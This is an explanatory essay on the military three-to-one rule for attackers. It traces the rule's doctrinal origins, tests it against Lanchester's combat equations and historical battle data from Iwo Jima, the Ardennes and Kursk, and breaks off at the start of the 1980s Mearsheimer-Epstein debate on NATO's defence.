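# The three-to-one rule and the measured advantage of the defender in battle

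## What does the three-to-one rule say, and where did it come from?

The three-to-one rule is a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to succeed. Officers have used it to work out how many troops an operation needs, umpires have used it to settle mock battles, and analysts in the 1980s used it to judge whether NATO could hold Western Europe against a Soviet invasion. The rule quantifies an advantage long observed in land warfare. Defenders can choose their ground, dig in, lay obstacles and sight their weapons beforehand, while attackers have to expose themselves to reach them.

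The attacker is the side that moves forward to take ground or destroy the force holding it, and the defender is the side that tries to stop it. The words describe a battle and not a war, so an invaded country's army becomes the attacker whenever it counterattacks. The force ratio is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, and 3:1 means three attackers for each defender. (American manuals put the friendly side first, so an American defender outnumbered three to one appears in them as 1:3.)

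If 12,000 attackers face 8,000 defenders, the overall force ratio is 1.5:1. If the defenders spread themselves evenly across four sectors and the attackers send 6,000 soldiers into one of them, they meet 2,000 defenders there, so the local force ratio is 3:1. The other 6,000 attackers face equal numbers elsewhere. If the attackers then lose 600 soldiers in a day's fighting in the main sector and the defenders lose 200, the exchange ratio, meaning attackers lost for each defender lost, is 3:1. Their fractional loss rates are equal, because each side has lost a tenth of its soldiers in that sector.

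The break-even force ratio is the ratio at which neither side is favoured. This can mean that both sides are equally likely to win, or that both lose the same fraction of their forces. Davis (1995) uses the second definition in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a study for the research institute RAND. The two definitions can give different ratios, because an army can lose a smaller share of its soldiers than its opponent and still give up first.

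### Several rules under one name

People who cite the rule mean different things by it. Most often they mean a minimum for planning, that an attacker should not assault a prepared position with less than a 3:1 advantage. This minimum is a precaution, so it could be good advice even if attackers often won with less.

Another version of the rule is that a defender facing three times his own strength still wins about half the time. An even chance of winning is a strange minimum for an attacker. This version also fits the records badly, since attackers in The Dupuy Institute's collection of battles win well over half the time at 3:1.

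Other claims concern casualties. In *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (2009), Christopher Lawrence, who directs The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies combat through historical data, identifies three. A 1992 RAND paper by Patrick Allen states that attacker and defender lose equal fractions of their forces at 3:1, provided that the terrain is mixed and the defences are prepared. The other two claims come from *Maneuver Control*, the US Army's manual for umpires of training exercises. In the 1958 edition, casualties are inversely proportional to combat power, so an attacker with a three-to-one superiority loses a third as many soldiers as the defender. A table for armoured forces in the 1967 edition gives both sides equal numbers of casualties at 3:1.

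Applied to the sector in the example, where 6,000 attackers meet 2,000 defenders and the defenders lose 200, the three versions come out like this:

| Version | Exchange ratio at 3:1 | Attackers lost | Local force ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractional losses (RAND, 1992) | 3:1 | 600 | 3.0:1 |
| Equal absolute losses (*Maneuver Control*, 1967, armour) | 1:1 | 200 | 3.2:1 |
| Attacker loses a third as many (*Maneuver Control*, 1958) | 1:3 | 67 | 3.3:1 |

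The attacker's losses differ ninefold between the top and bottom rows. 3:1 is a break-even point only in the top row. In the other two, the attacker wears the defender down, and the force ratio moves further in the attacker's favour with each day of fighting. The 1958 formula is odder, because it makes no allowance for the strength of the defence unless the umpire had already included one in the combat power scores. Two forces of equal combat power would lose equally under it. Lawrence compared all three versions with several hundred battles and found no support for any of them.

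### The US Army's planning ratios

The planning version survives in current American doctrine as a table. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists these "historical minimum planning ratios", with the friendly force first:

| Friendly mission | Friendly : enemy |
|---|---|
| Hasty defence | 1:2.5 |
| Deliberate defence | 1:3 |
| Hasty attack | 2.5:1 |
| Deliberate attack | 3:1 |
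| Delay (giving up ground slowly to gain time) | 1:6 |
| Counterattack | 1:1 |
| Penetration (leading element) | 18:1 |

The 18:1 ratio, far higher than the others, applies only to the unit leading a penetration, which is an attack on a narrow front. The Army's 2017 operations manual has a diagram of a corps making such an attack, with ratios of 3:1 for the supporting operations, 9:1 for the decisive one, and 18:1 for the lead battalion. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Force Ratios* (2018) reproduces the diagram. The manual describes the American breakout from Normandy in July 1944 as a classic penetration, but gives no source for the ratios.

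The labels in the table seem to have changed. In *Course of Action Development, Defense*, a 1995 course outline from the U.S. Army Intelligence Center and School, the two attack ratios depend on the state of the defence. An attacker needs 3:1 against a prepared or fortified position and 2.5:1 against a hasty position, one that the defender has had little time to prepare. By 2020 the rows were labelled "hasty attack" and "deliberate attack", which describe the attacker's preparation. Taken literally, the newer labels mean that a better prepared attacker needs more troops. The older reading makes more sense, and The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities* still gives it, adding that the Marine Corps uses the same ratios.

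A second oddity is that the table uses the same ratio as the minimum for both sides, since an attacker needs at least three to one for a deliberate attack and a defender needs at least one to three for a deliberate defence. If two armies trained on this table met at exactly 3:1, both staffs would conclude that they had enough troops.

The Army does not present the ratios as predictions. Under the 2020 guide, planners calculate a ratio at each place where their forces will meet the enemy. They then judge whether factors such as morale, the quality of leaders and time in position lift their side above the planning figure. If not, they can ask for more troops, accept risk somewhere less important, or carry out tasks one after another instead of all at once. The guide itself calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best". The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One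 Rule* (2019) accepts the ratios for laying out forces at the start, since a unit that begins outnumbered three to one can still receive reinforcements or artillery support, or fall back to better ground. It objects to the word "historical" because it gives the table an authority that the battle records do not support.

### How far back the number goes

The best-known early figure is two to one. In the passage Lawrence quotes, Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, could find very few battles that a much smaller army had won. Frederick the Great beat 80,000 Austrians at Leuthen with about 30,000 men, and 50,000 allied troops at Rossbach with 25,000. Clausewitz concluded that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an opponent twice his strength, and that a superiority of no more than two to one should be enough for victory, however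 bad the other circumstances.

He was comparing the sizes of whole armies on one battlefield, not the numbers an attacker needs, and at Leuthen the smaller army attacked. His remark is about how large a numerical disadvantage generalship can overcome. It is compatible with a rule that assaults on fortified positions need a local advantage of three to one, but hardly with a rule that attackers in general need three to one to win.

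The rule's American history supposedly begins in the Civil War. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), a monograph by an Army major at the service's School of Advanced Military Studies, cites Trevor Dupuy, the soldier and historian who founded The Dupuy Institute. Dupuy pointed to an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln argued to General Henry Halleck that the ratio of forces defending Richmond could also serve for the defence of Washington. Lincoln was reasoning from a force ratio, but Christian's account of the letter does not put that ratio at three to one.

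Christian's earliest example of the 3:1 ratio comes from the British official historian James Edmonds, who wrote that German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 required it against a defender of equal training, equipment and morale. Edmonds published this in 1948, in a volume on the campaigns of 1917, so his account is rather distant from the events.

The War Department's 1941 Victory Plan, which estimated the forces needed to win the Second World War, started from an overall superiority of 2:1 rather than 3:1, describing it as "normally considered necessary before undertaking offensive operations". Major Albert Wedemeyer, who led the work, saw that this would take 700 to 900 Allied divisions, more than the Allies could raise, so he turned to aircraft and machines to make up the difference.

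The three-to-one ratio entered Army doctrine through rules for wargame umpires. According to Christian, the first doctrinal text to include force ratios was the 1955 edition of *Maneuver Control*, which is three years older than the edition Lawrence cites. Under its rules, a unit could advance only with a decisive superiority of fire, seldom less than 2:1 and generally 3:1 or 4:1. Against a defender behind cover with clear fields of fire, the requirement rose to 5:1 or more. So the first American 3:1 figure was not for attacking a well-prepared defence. As far as Lawrence can tell, nobody derived it from evidence. He describes the ratios in the various editions as rules that anonymous writers put together so that umpires could decide wargames. Looking back on such exercises, General Omar Bradley thought that the umpires' strict use of ratios had taught commanders to hold back or to surrender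 needlessly.

By 1965 the figure was in common use. General William Westmoreland's staff in Vietnam wanted ten soldiers for every insurgent, and when he saw that he could not get that many, he fell back on 3:1 as the ratio for a conventional attack. In 1976 the figure appeared in the Army's main operations manual, written under General William DePuy (a different man from Trevor Dupuy). There it was a rule for defenders, who were supposed to be able to beat an attacker that had about three times their combat power. Attackers needed at least 6:1. The later planning table closed the gap between the two ratios.

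DePuy is also the only one of these sources to offer a calculation. In a 1979 article, he wrote that Army analysts had calculated a ratio of 2.6 from a database of battles compiled by Trevor Dupuy's research group, and that the Army used 3 because it was "a good round figure". This may explain the number in the 1976 manual, but not its origin, because umpires had been using it for twenty years by then. Christian suspects that this earlier use influenced the Army's decision to round up.

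The claim that the defender wins half the time was the last part of the rule to appear. The Dupuy Institute traced it to Student Text 100-9, a July 1991 planning handbook from the Army's staff college, which introduces it with "Historical experience has shown" without naming any battles. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center and School repeated the claim in 1995, explaining that the defender has cover, chooses the ground, sights weapons for best effect, can fire first and can use obstacles. These are reasons to expect some advantage, but they don't explain why the ratio should be three to one rather than two or four to one. By 2020, the U.S. Army's reference guide had changed the "approximately 50-50" chance to a probability of "over a 51%" without explaining the increase.

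The Dupuy Institute knows of no publication before 1991 that gives even odds at 3:1, but allows that one may exist. A former officer, commenting on its page, remembered learning 3:1 at an Army staff school in 1983, with planning ratios of 1:3 in the main battle area and 1:6 for the covering force, but he did not mention even odds. The idea could plausibly have come from the 1976 manual, if its claim that a defender should be able to beat three times his strength was later restated as a claim that he does so half the time. This is a guess, and neither Christian nor the Institute cites a document that makes the connection.

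### Three times what?

None of these versions defines what a staff should count. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) found no formal method in American doctrine. Planners make a rough estimate from the fighting units two levels below their own, so a brigade staff counts companies. The doctrine does not specify whether strength means troops or weapons.

The meaning of the rule depends on the unit being counted. If the unit is the soldier, better weapons or training might let a side manage with less than 3:1. If the unit is a weighted score, the ratio already includes the weapons. A table in the 1995 course outline scores a company of Soviet-style infantry in wheeled carriers at 1.0, a company of American M1A1 tanks at 3.2 and a company of old T-55 tanks at 0.9. One M1A1 company attacking one T-55 company therefore has a force ratio of about 3.6:1,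 which satisfies the rule without any numerical superiority. The outline describes the values as subjective and invites officers to draw up their own.

The outline's worked example sets an American brigade of seven companies against an enemy division whose regiments contain 51. Counting companies, the brigade faces odds of 7.3:1. Adjusting for all the units being below full strength lowers this to about 5.5:1, and applying the weighted scores as well gives 4.0:1, the outline's answer. Counting only the enemy's first wave gives 1.6:1. The same brigade can therefore be within the 1:3 limit for a defender or well outside it, depending on how the forces are counted.

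Counting by type of unit is no more reliable. The 1991 handbook suggested that planners could get a ratio of roughly 1:3 by setting an American battalion against an enemy regiment. The officer who commented on The Dupuy Institute's page calculated that, with units of the late 1970s and the 1980s, a battalion of three to five companies would face a regiment of about fourteen, a ratio of between 1:2.8 and 1:4.6.

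Weighted scores also make it easy to count the same advantage twice. According to the notes to the 1995 table, its ratios already account for terrain and mission, but not for surprise, weather, supply, morale or skill. A planner who raises the defender's score for a good hilltop position, and then still requires the attacker to have a 3:1 advantage, counts the hill's advantage twice.

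## What do Lanchester's equations say about numbers, and do battles obey them?

Each of the casualty rules attached to 3:1 implies a relationship between numbers and losses. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, expressed such relationships as equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), which drew on the air fighting of the First World War and on Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. A Russian, M. Osipov, had published similar equations the year before. Analysts have used equations derived from these to calculate losses in models of war ever since.

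Lanchester's equations give two laws. Under the square law, a force's fighting strength is its kill rate (how many enemies each soldier puts out of action per unit of time) times the square of its numbers. Under the linear law, it is the kill rate times the numbers. To match an attacker with three times his numbers, a defender therefore needs nine times the attacker's kill rate under the square law, but only three times under the linear law.

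### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that all the soldiers on both sides can see and shoot at the enemy, and that a soldier who hits one target turns to another. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how effective they are. Let A be the number of attackers and D the number of defenders, with kill rates a and b. The rates at which the two numbers change are

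dA/dt = −bD

dD/dt = −aA

In a short time t, the attackers lose bDt soldiers. When a number falls by a small amount, its square falls by about twice the number times that amount, so A² falls by 2A × bDt, and aA² falls by 2abADt. The defenders lose aAt soldiers over the same time, so bD² falls by b × 2D × aAt, which is also 2abADt. The two quantities always fall by the same amount, and so the difference between them,

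aA² − bD²

never changes during the battle. If it is positive at the start, the attackers cannot be the side that reaches zero, because the difference would then be negative. They win any fight to the finish.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which one side has twice as many units and the other side's units are three times as effective. Doubling the numbers multiplies fighting strength by four and tripling the kill rate multiplies it by three, so the larger side wins, with half its units left. A position that multiplies a force's kill rate by some factor multiplies its effective numbers only by the square root of that factor. This square root is the strength multiplier. The calculation assumes that both sides commit everything at once, and a smaller force does better if it can fight the enemy one part at a time.

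Squaring also makes it risky to use weighted scores in the equations. MacKay considers a force of 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, with each tank worth 30 soldiers, which gives a score of 1,600. An analyst who squares the score gets 2.56 million. But the weight of 30 describes how well a tank fights, and the formula should square only the number of units, not their quality. The correct strength is the average effectiveness of the 1,020 units times the square of 1,020, or about 1.63 million, if the enemy destroys tanks as easily as soldiers. That is a large assumption, but squaring the score would be wrong even without it.

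### Unaimed fire, duels and the linear law

Gunners who cannot see their targets have to fire into an area and hope. How many soldiers they hit depends on how many guns are firing and also on how many soldiers are in the area, so both numbers appear in both equations:

dA/dt = −bAD

dD/dt = −aAD

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes the right-hand sides identical, so aA and bD fall at the same rate and aA − bD stays constant. The kill rates here are per enemy soldier in the area. Fighting strength is now proportional to numbers, because a larger force fires more shells but also gives the enemy more to hit. MacKay adds that a force can make unaimed fire less effective by spreading out, since the same number of shells then falls on fewer soldiers per acre.

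Lanchester also considered hand-to-hand fighting. If soldiers can only fight in pairs, the surplus soldiers on the larger side have to wait, and losses depend on the number of duels and who tends to win them. Extra soldiers make the army last longer but do not help it kill faster. The ratio of losses is again fixed, so the linear law holds.

### What three to one requires of the defender

A draw at 3:1 means the fighting strengths are equal when A is three times D. Under the square law, a × 3² must equal b × 1², so the defenders need nine times the attackers' kill rate. Under the linear law, they need three times the attackers' rate.

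A ninefold difference in kill rates is more plausible than it sounds, because a kill rate depends on both how well soldiers shoot and how hard their targets are to hit. If trenches cut the attackers' hits to a third and prepared fields of fire triple the defenders' hits, the difference is ninefold.

The table shows how a fight to the finish between 60 attackers and 20 defenders ends under each law as the defenders' advantage grows.

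| Defenders' kill rate ÷ attackers' | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 attackers left | 40 attackers left |
| 3 | 49 attackers left | Draw |
| 6 | 35 attackers left | 10 defenders left |
| 9 | Draw | 13 defenders left |
| 12 | 10 defenders left | 15 defenders left |

If the defenders are six times as effective, attackers who outnumber them three to one win with more than half their force intact under Lanchester's square law but are wiped out under his linear law.

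In the square-law draw, 60 attackers with a kill rate of 1 face 20 defenders with a kill rate of 9. At first, the attackers put 60 defenders out of action per unit of time, and the defenders put 180 attackers out of action. Both rates fall as the number of soldiers still shooting falls. About 44 attackers and 15 defenders remain after a tenth of a unit of time, 33 and 11 after a fifth, and 3 and 1 after a whole unit. The force ratio and the exchange ratio both stay at 3:1 throughout, so the two sides lose the same fraction of their soldiers. In this model the two meanings of "break-even" therefore coincide, as long as both sides are willing to lose the same fraction before giving up.

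The square law also shows how large a kill-rate advantage the defenders need for each of the three casualty rules to hold at 3:1. At those odds, the ratio of attacker to defender losses is a third of the defenders' advantage. The rule in the 1992 RAND paper, that both sides lose equal fractions of their forces, therefore requires a ninefold advantage. The 1967 umpires' rule for armour, that both sides lose equal numbers, requires a threefold advantage. The 1958 rule, that the attacker loses a third as many soldiers as the defender, requires no advantage.

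Real fighting can also follow a different law for each side. MacKay considers a small, very effective force surrounded by targets. It kills faster when there are more enemies to find, while the larger side cannot bring its numbers to bear. Suppose 100 soldiers fight 1,000 and have 50 times their kill rate. Under the ordinary square law, the 1,000 win and keep about 700. Under MacKay's mixed equations, only about 80 of the 1,000 are left by the time the small force has lost half its soldiers, and the small force is on its way to winning. Whether quality can make up for being outnumbered ten to one therefore depends on the assumption about how easily each side can find the other.

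### Adding chance

In Lanchester's original equations, the side that starts ahead always wins. A simple way to add luck is to let soldiers fall one at a time. When 60 attackers with a kill rate of 1 face 20 defenders with a kill rate of 9, the defenders inflict losses three times as fast, so there is a three in four chance that the next soldier to fall is an attacker. Each casualty changes the numbers, which changes the odds for the next one. This is a Markov model, meaning that the odds depend only on the current state.

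Kress and Talmor (1999), in *A new look at the 3:1 rule of combat*, applied Markov versions of Lanchester's equations to the rule. According to Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Kress and Talmor concluded that whether the rule holds depends on the relative kill rates and on how much loss each side will tolerate. Liang and Zhong reached the same conclusion by another method.

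Liang and Zhong, of China's National University of Defense Technology, treat the two armies like a pair of particles pushed about by random knocks, which are bigger when the armies are bigger. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths a battle could take. Their main example is the one above, with 60 attackers, 20 defenders and kill rates of 1 and 9. After a fifth of a unit of time, they find a broad range of possible strengths. The ordinary square law's prediction of 33 attackers and 11 defenders lies in the most probable part of that range.

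The more useful part of their paper concerns breaking points, since armies rarely fight to the last soldier. Suppose the attackers give up after losing 30% of their force and the defenders after losing 50%. The attackers then break at 42 soldiers and the defenders at 10. Under the square law, the defenders' kill-rate advantage in a draw is the fall in A² divided by the fall in D²:

(60² − 42²) ÷ (20² − 10²) = 1,836 ÷ 300 = 6.12

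So a defender willing to take heavier losses needs 6.12 times the attackers' kill rate instead of nine times. If both sides break at the same percentage of losses, the required ratio is 9.0 whatever that percentage is. These critical ratios come from the square law alone and do not involve chance.

With chance included, the critical ratio is no longer a sharp boundary. When the defenders' advantage is below it and both sides tolerate equal losses, the attacker's probability of winning starts high and gradually falls towards 50% as the battle goes on. Above it, the probability starts low and gradually rises. When the defenders tolerate heavier losses, Liang and Zhong find that 3:1 is unfavourable to the attacker even if the defenders' advantage is somewhat below 6.12.

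Liang and Zhong take 3:1 as an input, work out what kill rates would make the battle a draw, and then vary those rates. They use no battle data, so their results are not evidence that defenders can hold off three times their number. The same method would work equally well if the real break-even ratio were 2:1, and would give a critical kill-rate ratio of four.

### Iwo Jima

To find out which law a battle followed, an analyst needs daily records of each side's strength and losses, and such records are rare. The totals at the beginning and end are not enough, because either law can fit them with suitable kill rates.

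Most of the later tests use a general form of the equations that Jerome Bracken proposed in 1995, in which a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and its own numbers raised to a power q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has p = 1 and q = 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so an army's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's, as they might if most of them came from disease. To lose the same fraction of its force as the attacker, a defender outnumbered 3:1 needs a kill-rate advantage of 3 to the power 1 + p − q. This is nine under the square law, three under the linear law and one under the logarithmic law, where being outnumbered is no disadvantage.

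R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 when a model reproduces the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than predicting the average every time.

The square law's best result was also its earliest, J. H. Engel's 1954 fit to the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The Americans had 54,000 troops in action at the start and another 19,000 arrived within a week, against 21,500 Japanese, nearly all of whom died. Engel divided the Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get the American kill rate, 0.0106 per day, and found a Japanese kill rate of 0.0544 in a similar way. On average, a Japanese soldier put an American out of action every 18 days, while an American took 94 days to do the same to a Japanese soldier. The defenders' kill rate was about five times the attackers', and their strength multiplier is the square root of that ratio, about 2.3. The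 Americans landed 3.4 times as many troops as the Japanese had, so under the square law they should have won.

Engel judged by eye that his curve matched the daily American strength. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calculated an R² of 0.9937 for it. He then fitted the alternatives to the same data by trying billions of combinations of kill rates and exponents:

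| Model | p | q | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 0.9944 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 0.9027 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0.9414 |
| Best fit with free exponents | 1.05 | 0 | 0.9946 |

Robert Samz had also found a good fit to the square law in 1972, using different figures for the timing of the landings. But Stymfal found that a wide range of other exponents also gave an R² above 0.99, so the close fit does not single out the square law. He attributes this to the missing Japanese records. Nobody has daily figures for the defenders, so the modelled Japanese force can shrink along whatever path fits the American curve, as long as it begins at 21,500 and ends near zero.

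It is easy to score well on this measure, too. An army's total strength changes slowly, and the biggest movements in the curve come from the arrival of 19,000 reinforcements, which every model takes as an input. Stymfal's program also scores how closely the modelled and actual strengths move together, so the linear law scores well even though its curve runs too low throughout.

Iwo Jima also fit Lanchester's assumptions about as closely as a land battle can. Stymfal points out that the same side attacked throughout, the fighting was continuous, there were no sweeping manoeuvres and the defenders fought to the death.

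### The Ardennes and Kursk

Daily records for both sides only became available in convenient form with two databases, one on the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and one on the battle of Kursk in July 1943. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) dates them to 1989 and 1996. Christopher Lawrence, whose comparison of the casualty rules with battle records was described earlier, managed the work on both.

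Bracken's study came first and covered ten days of the Ardennes campaign. He added a factor for which side was attacking and concluded that the linear law fitted best. According to Stymfal's review, Bracken's results also gave a clear advantage to the attacker, which is hard to reconcile with a rule based on the strength of the defence. That advantage may only reflect each army's choice to attack when conditions suited it.

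Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added data on air sorties and estimated the exponents by regression. He found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted. Stymfal gives Fricker's best exponents as p = 0 and q = 3. Taken literally, they mean that the enemy's numbers had no effect on an army's losses, and that doubling an army multiplied its own losses by eight. This is hard to believe as a description of how soldiers get hit. Dean Hartley, working on the same campaign without Bracken's tactical factor, found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, returned to the square law and tried to improve its fit by adding variables for tactics and for when the battle shifted.

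Analyses of one campaign had now supported at least three incompatible laws. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) mapped how well each combination of exponents fitted the data and found that many very different combinations did about equally well. Small changes in method could therefore move the best fit a long way, which explained the conflicting results. None of the three basic laws fitted either battle well or consistently beat the others.

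Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, tried harder to give the laws a fair chance at Kursk. They counted only the units that were fighting on each day, and they also split the battle into phases according to what the Germans were doing: attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty defences, defending against counterattacks, and withdrawing. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, bring the results of these studies together:

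| Data | Square law R² | Linear law R² | Logarithmic law R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers only | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons weighted | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk, all forces | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, units in combat only | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

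A much cruder method fits about as well as the bottom row. Lucas and Dinges also got an R² of about 0.8 by ignoring force sizes and assuming that each side's daily losses equalled its average for the phase. Losses depended mainly on whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences or withdrawing, and once that was known, force sizes added almost nothing to the fit.

Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses at Kursk was higher on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, with a correlation of 0.70. Under the square law, the ratio should have been lower on those days, and under the linear law it should have been unrelated to either side's numbers. The data contradicted both laws, which left only the logarithmic law.

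The analyst L. R. Speight had suggested one explanation, that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting. An army's size would then predict its own losses without causing them. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it could produce the whole pattern, and they consider the support for the logarithmic law unequivocal. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two weeks of one battle, in which the two armies' numbers rose and fell together.

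Their best clue is that the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law predicts such a relationship if the amount of firing stands in for the number of shooters. But from the fourth day at Kursk, the amount the Germans fired had no relation to how many soldiers they had, contrary to the assumption in Lanchester's equations that twice as many soldiers fire twice as much.

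Forecasting losses is a harder test than fitting a curve to them afterwards. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the square law to predict each day's losses from the days before. At Iwo Jima the R² was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many earlier days they used. At Kursk it was negative for both armies in every version, and as low as −10 for the Germans, so the forecasts were worse than assuming the average daily loss. That comparison is a little unfair, because the average is known only after the battle. However, their alternative, which projects each army's strength from its own recent record without using the enemy's numbers, had a positive R² in every case.

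### Several hundred battles at once

Two well-documented campaigns could both be unusual, so other researchers looked for a pattern across many battles. Robert Helmbold and Dean Hartley did the best-known work. According to The Dupuy Institute, both men used versions of the same collection of about 600 battles, which Trevor Dupuy's companies had compiled, so their results are not independent. The institute also notes that Helmbold's version contained coding errors.

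MacKay reports Hartley's exponents as p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which means that an army's losses depended more on its own size than on the enemy's. With these exponents, a defender outnumbered 3:1 needs a kill-rate advantage of only about 2.2 for both sides to lose the same fraction of their forces, compared with nine under the square law. Osipov, who also worked from a large number of historical battles, had found a power of 3/2 for large battles, between the two laws, which would require an advantage of about 5.2.

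Helmbold started from the square law and looked at how it failed. If the law holds, the fall in A² divided by the fall in D² gives the defenders' kill-rate advantage, which can be calculated from the strengths at the start and end of a battle. This advantage should not vary systematically with the force ratio, but in the relationship that Helmbold found and Hartley later used, it changes as a power of that ratio. Hartley's exponents imply a power of about 1.3, at least when losses are small, so defenders facing 3:1 appear to have about four times the kill-rate advantage of defenders facing equal numbers.

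A large attacking force probably cannot get all its soldiers into the fight and gives the defenders more to aim at, which is a more plausible explanation than outnumbered soldiers becoming four times better shots. Commanders may also gather large forces mainly against strong positions, in which case the force ratio partly measures the strength of the defences. The exponents alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

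Lauren, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, favour the first kind of explanation. They cite an analysis of historical battles in which the attackers' casualties rise with the force ratio to the power 0.685, so attackers at 3:1 suffer about 2.1 times as many casualties as attackers at 1:1. They regard this as the opposite of what Lanchester's equations predict, but it is compatible with each attacker being safer in a larger force. If the defending force is the same size in both cases, three times as many attackers share 2.1 times the casualties, so each attacker's risk falls by about 30%.

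Lauren and colleagues object that Lanchester's equations ignore where the forces are on the battlefield. They ran a simulation in which simple automata moved about and shot at whatever came within range, with 30 on one side and 100 on the other, equally armed. The smaller side should have lost 5.3 times as many as the larger under Lanchester's equations, but the two sides lost about the same number. Each side began in a line that soon broke up into clusters, and Lauren's team attributes the result to the two forces spreading out in different patterns, which favoured the smaller one. The result comes from a computer model, not from real battles, but it shows how easily the square law's advantage of numbers can disappear. In other runs, the equations worked better when each side stayed in a single clump.

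### What the equations are still good for

Many who have tested the equations have given up on them as a description of large battles. The Dupuy Institute's summary of the tests on the Ardennes and Kursk is "they failed", and Lawrence regards the argument as settled. Pincombe and colleagues write that the equations have never been validated for complex land battles, despite ninety years of work and more than 700 theoretical developments. Seth Bonder, an operations researcher whom Stymfal reviews, rejected their general use because they treat whole armies as single masses, and preferred to calculate losses from more detailed models of the fighting. Joshua Epstein's alternative, the starting point for *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat*, links losses to the movement of the front as the defender withdraws.

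Modellers have kept using Lanchester's equations partly because they lack a better formula. A simulation of a war needs some rule for subtracting losses, and Lucas and Turkes found that with the right coefficients any of the three laws gives about the same result. But they chose the coefficients after seeing the casualties. Someone planning a future battle has to guess the coefficients, and the choice of law then matters a great deal, as the table of 60 attackers and 20 defenders shows.

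MacKay defends the equations more favorably, though he accepts that their general form is of little use for predicting a particular battle, since researchers have found such varied exponents. He is not surprised that the data fit badly, because records are hard to keep in a battle of constant, blind killing, and the battles with good records tend to consist of many small engagements. People who teach tactics still value the equations, because students who use them have to think about the conditions of a fight. Bracken made a similar distinction between kinds of fighting. He expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law where a campaign breaks up into small engagements in which the larger army does not usually have the larger force on the spot.

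The equations can be used to work out what an assumption implies. If attackers need 3:1 to break even against a prepared defence, and both sides can see and shoot at each other, then each defender must be nine times as effective at killing as each attacker. Engel's figure for Iwo Jima, where the defences were among the strongest of the war, was about five. If a planner thinks each entrenched soldier will have four times an attacker's kill rate, he should expect to break even at 2:1 if the fire is aimed and at 4:1 if it is not. He therefore needs to know which kind of fighting to expect before he can say how many soldiers are enough.

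## What did Mearsheimer and Epstein disagree about?

During the 1980s, American analysts argued over how many soldiers were needed to hold West Germany, and whether the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies could invade and win before NATO had time to reinforce. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, thought they could not, and the three-to-one rule was part of his argument. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, thought the rule was unsound and proposed a mathematical model instead. Most of their exchange appeared in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989.

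Mearsheimer and Epstein disagreed less about NATO's prospects than about how to assess them. Epstein also saw no reason why NATO should fail to deter a conventional attack, in a book on the 1988 defence budget that Kupchan (1989) quotes in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*. His conditions were that the allies keep their commitments, the United States move roughly one heavy division from its Persian Gulf force to NATO, and NATO prepare obstacles in the ground it meant to hold. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, went further, finding the two sides' ground forces roughly equal once he credited NATO for its spending on command and logistics.

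### From a count of weapons to a forecast

Mearsheimer's 1982 article, "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe", began with the forces on the two sides of the German border. The Warsaw Pact had advantages of 2.8:1 in artillery, 2.5:1 in tanks and 1.2:1 in standing manpower. All three ratios are below 3:1, though the first two are not far below. Mearsheimer thought that the better quality of NATO's artillery partly made up for its smaller number of guns.

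Analysts combined counts of guns, tanks and men into armoured division equivalents so that they could calculate a single force ratio. These scores weight all the weapons in a unit and express the total as a fraction of an average American armoured division. Kupchan cites Andrew Hamilton's estimate that after 100 days of mobilisation the Pact would have about 81 of these in central Europe and NATO about 46, an overall force ratio of roughly 1.8:1.

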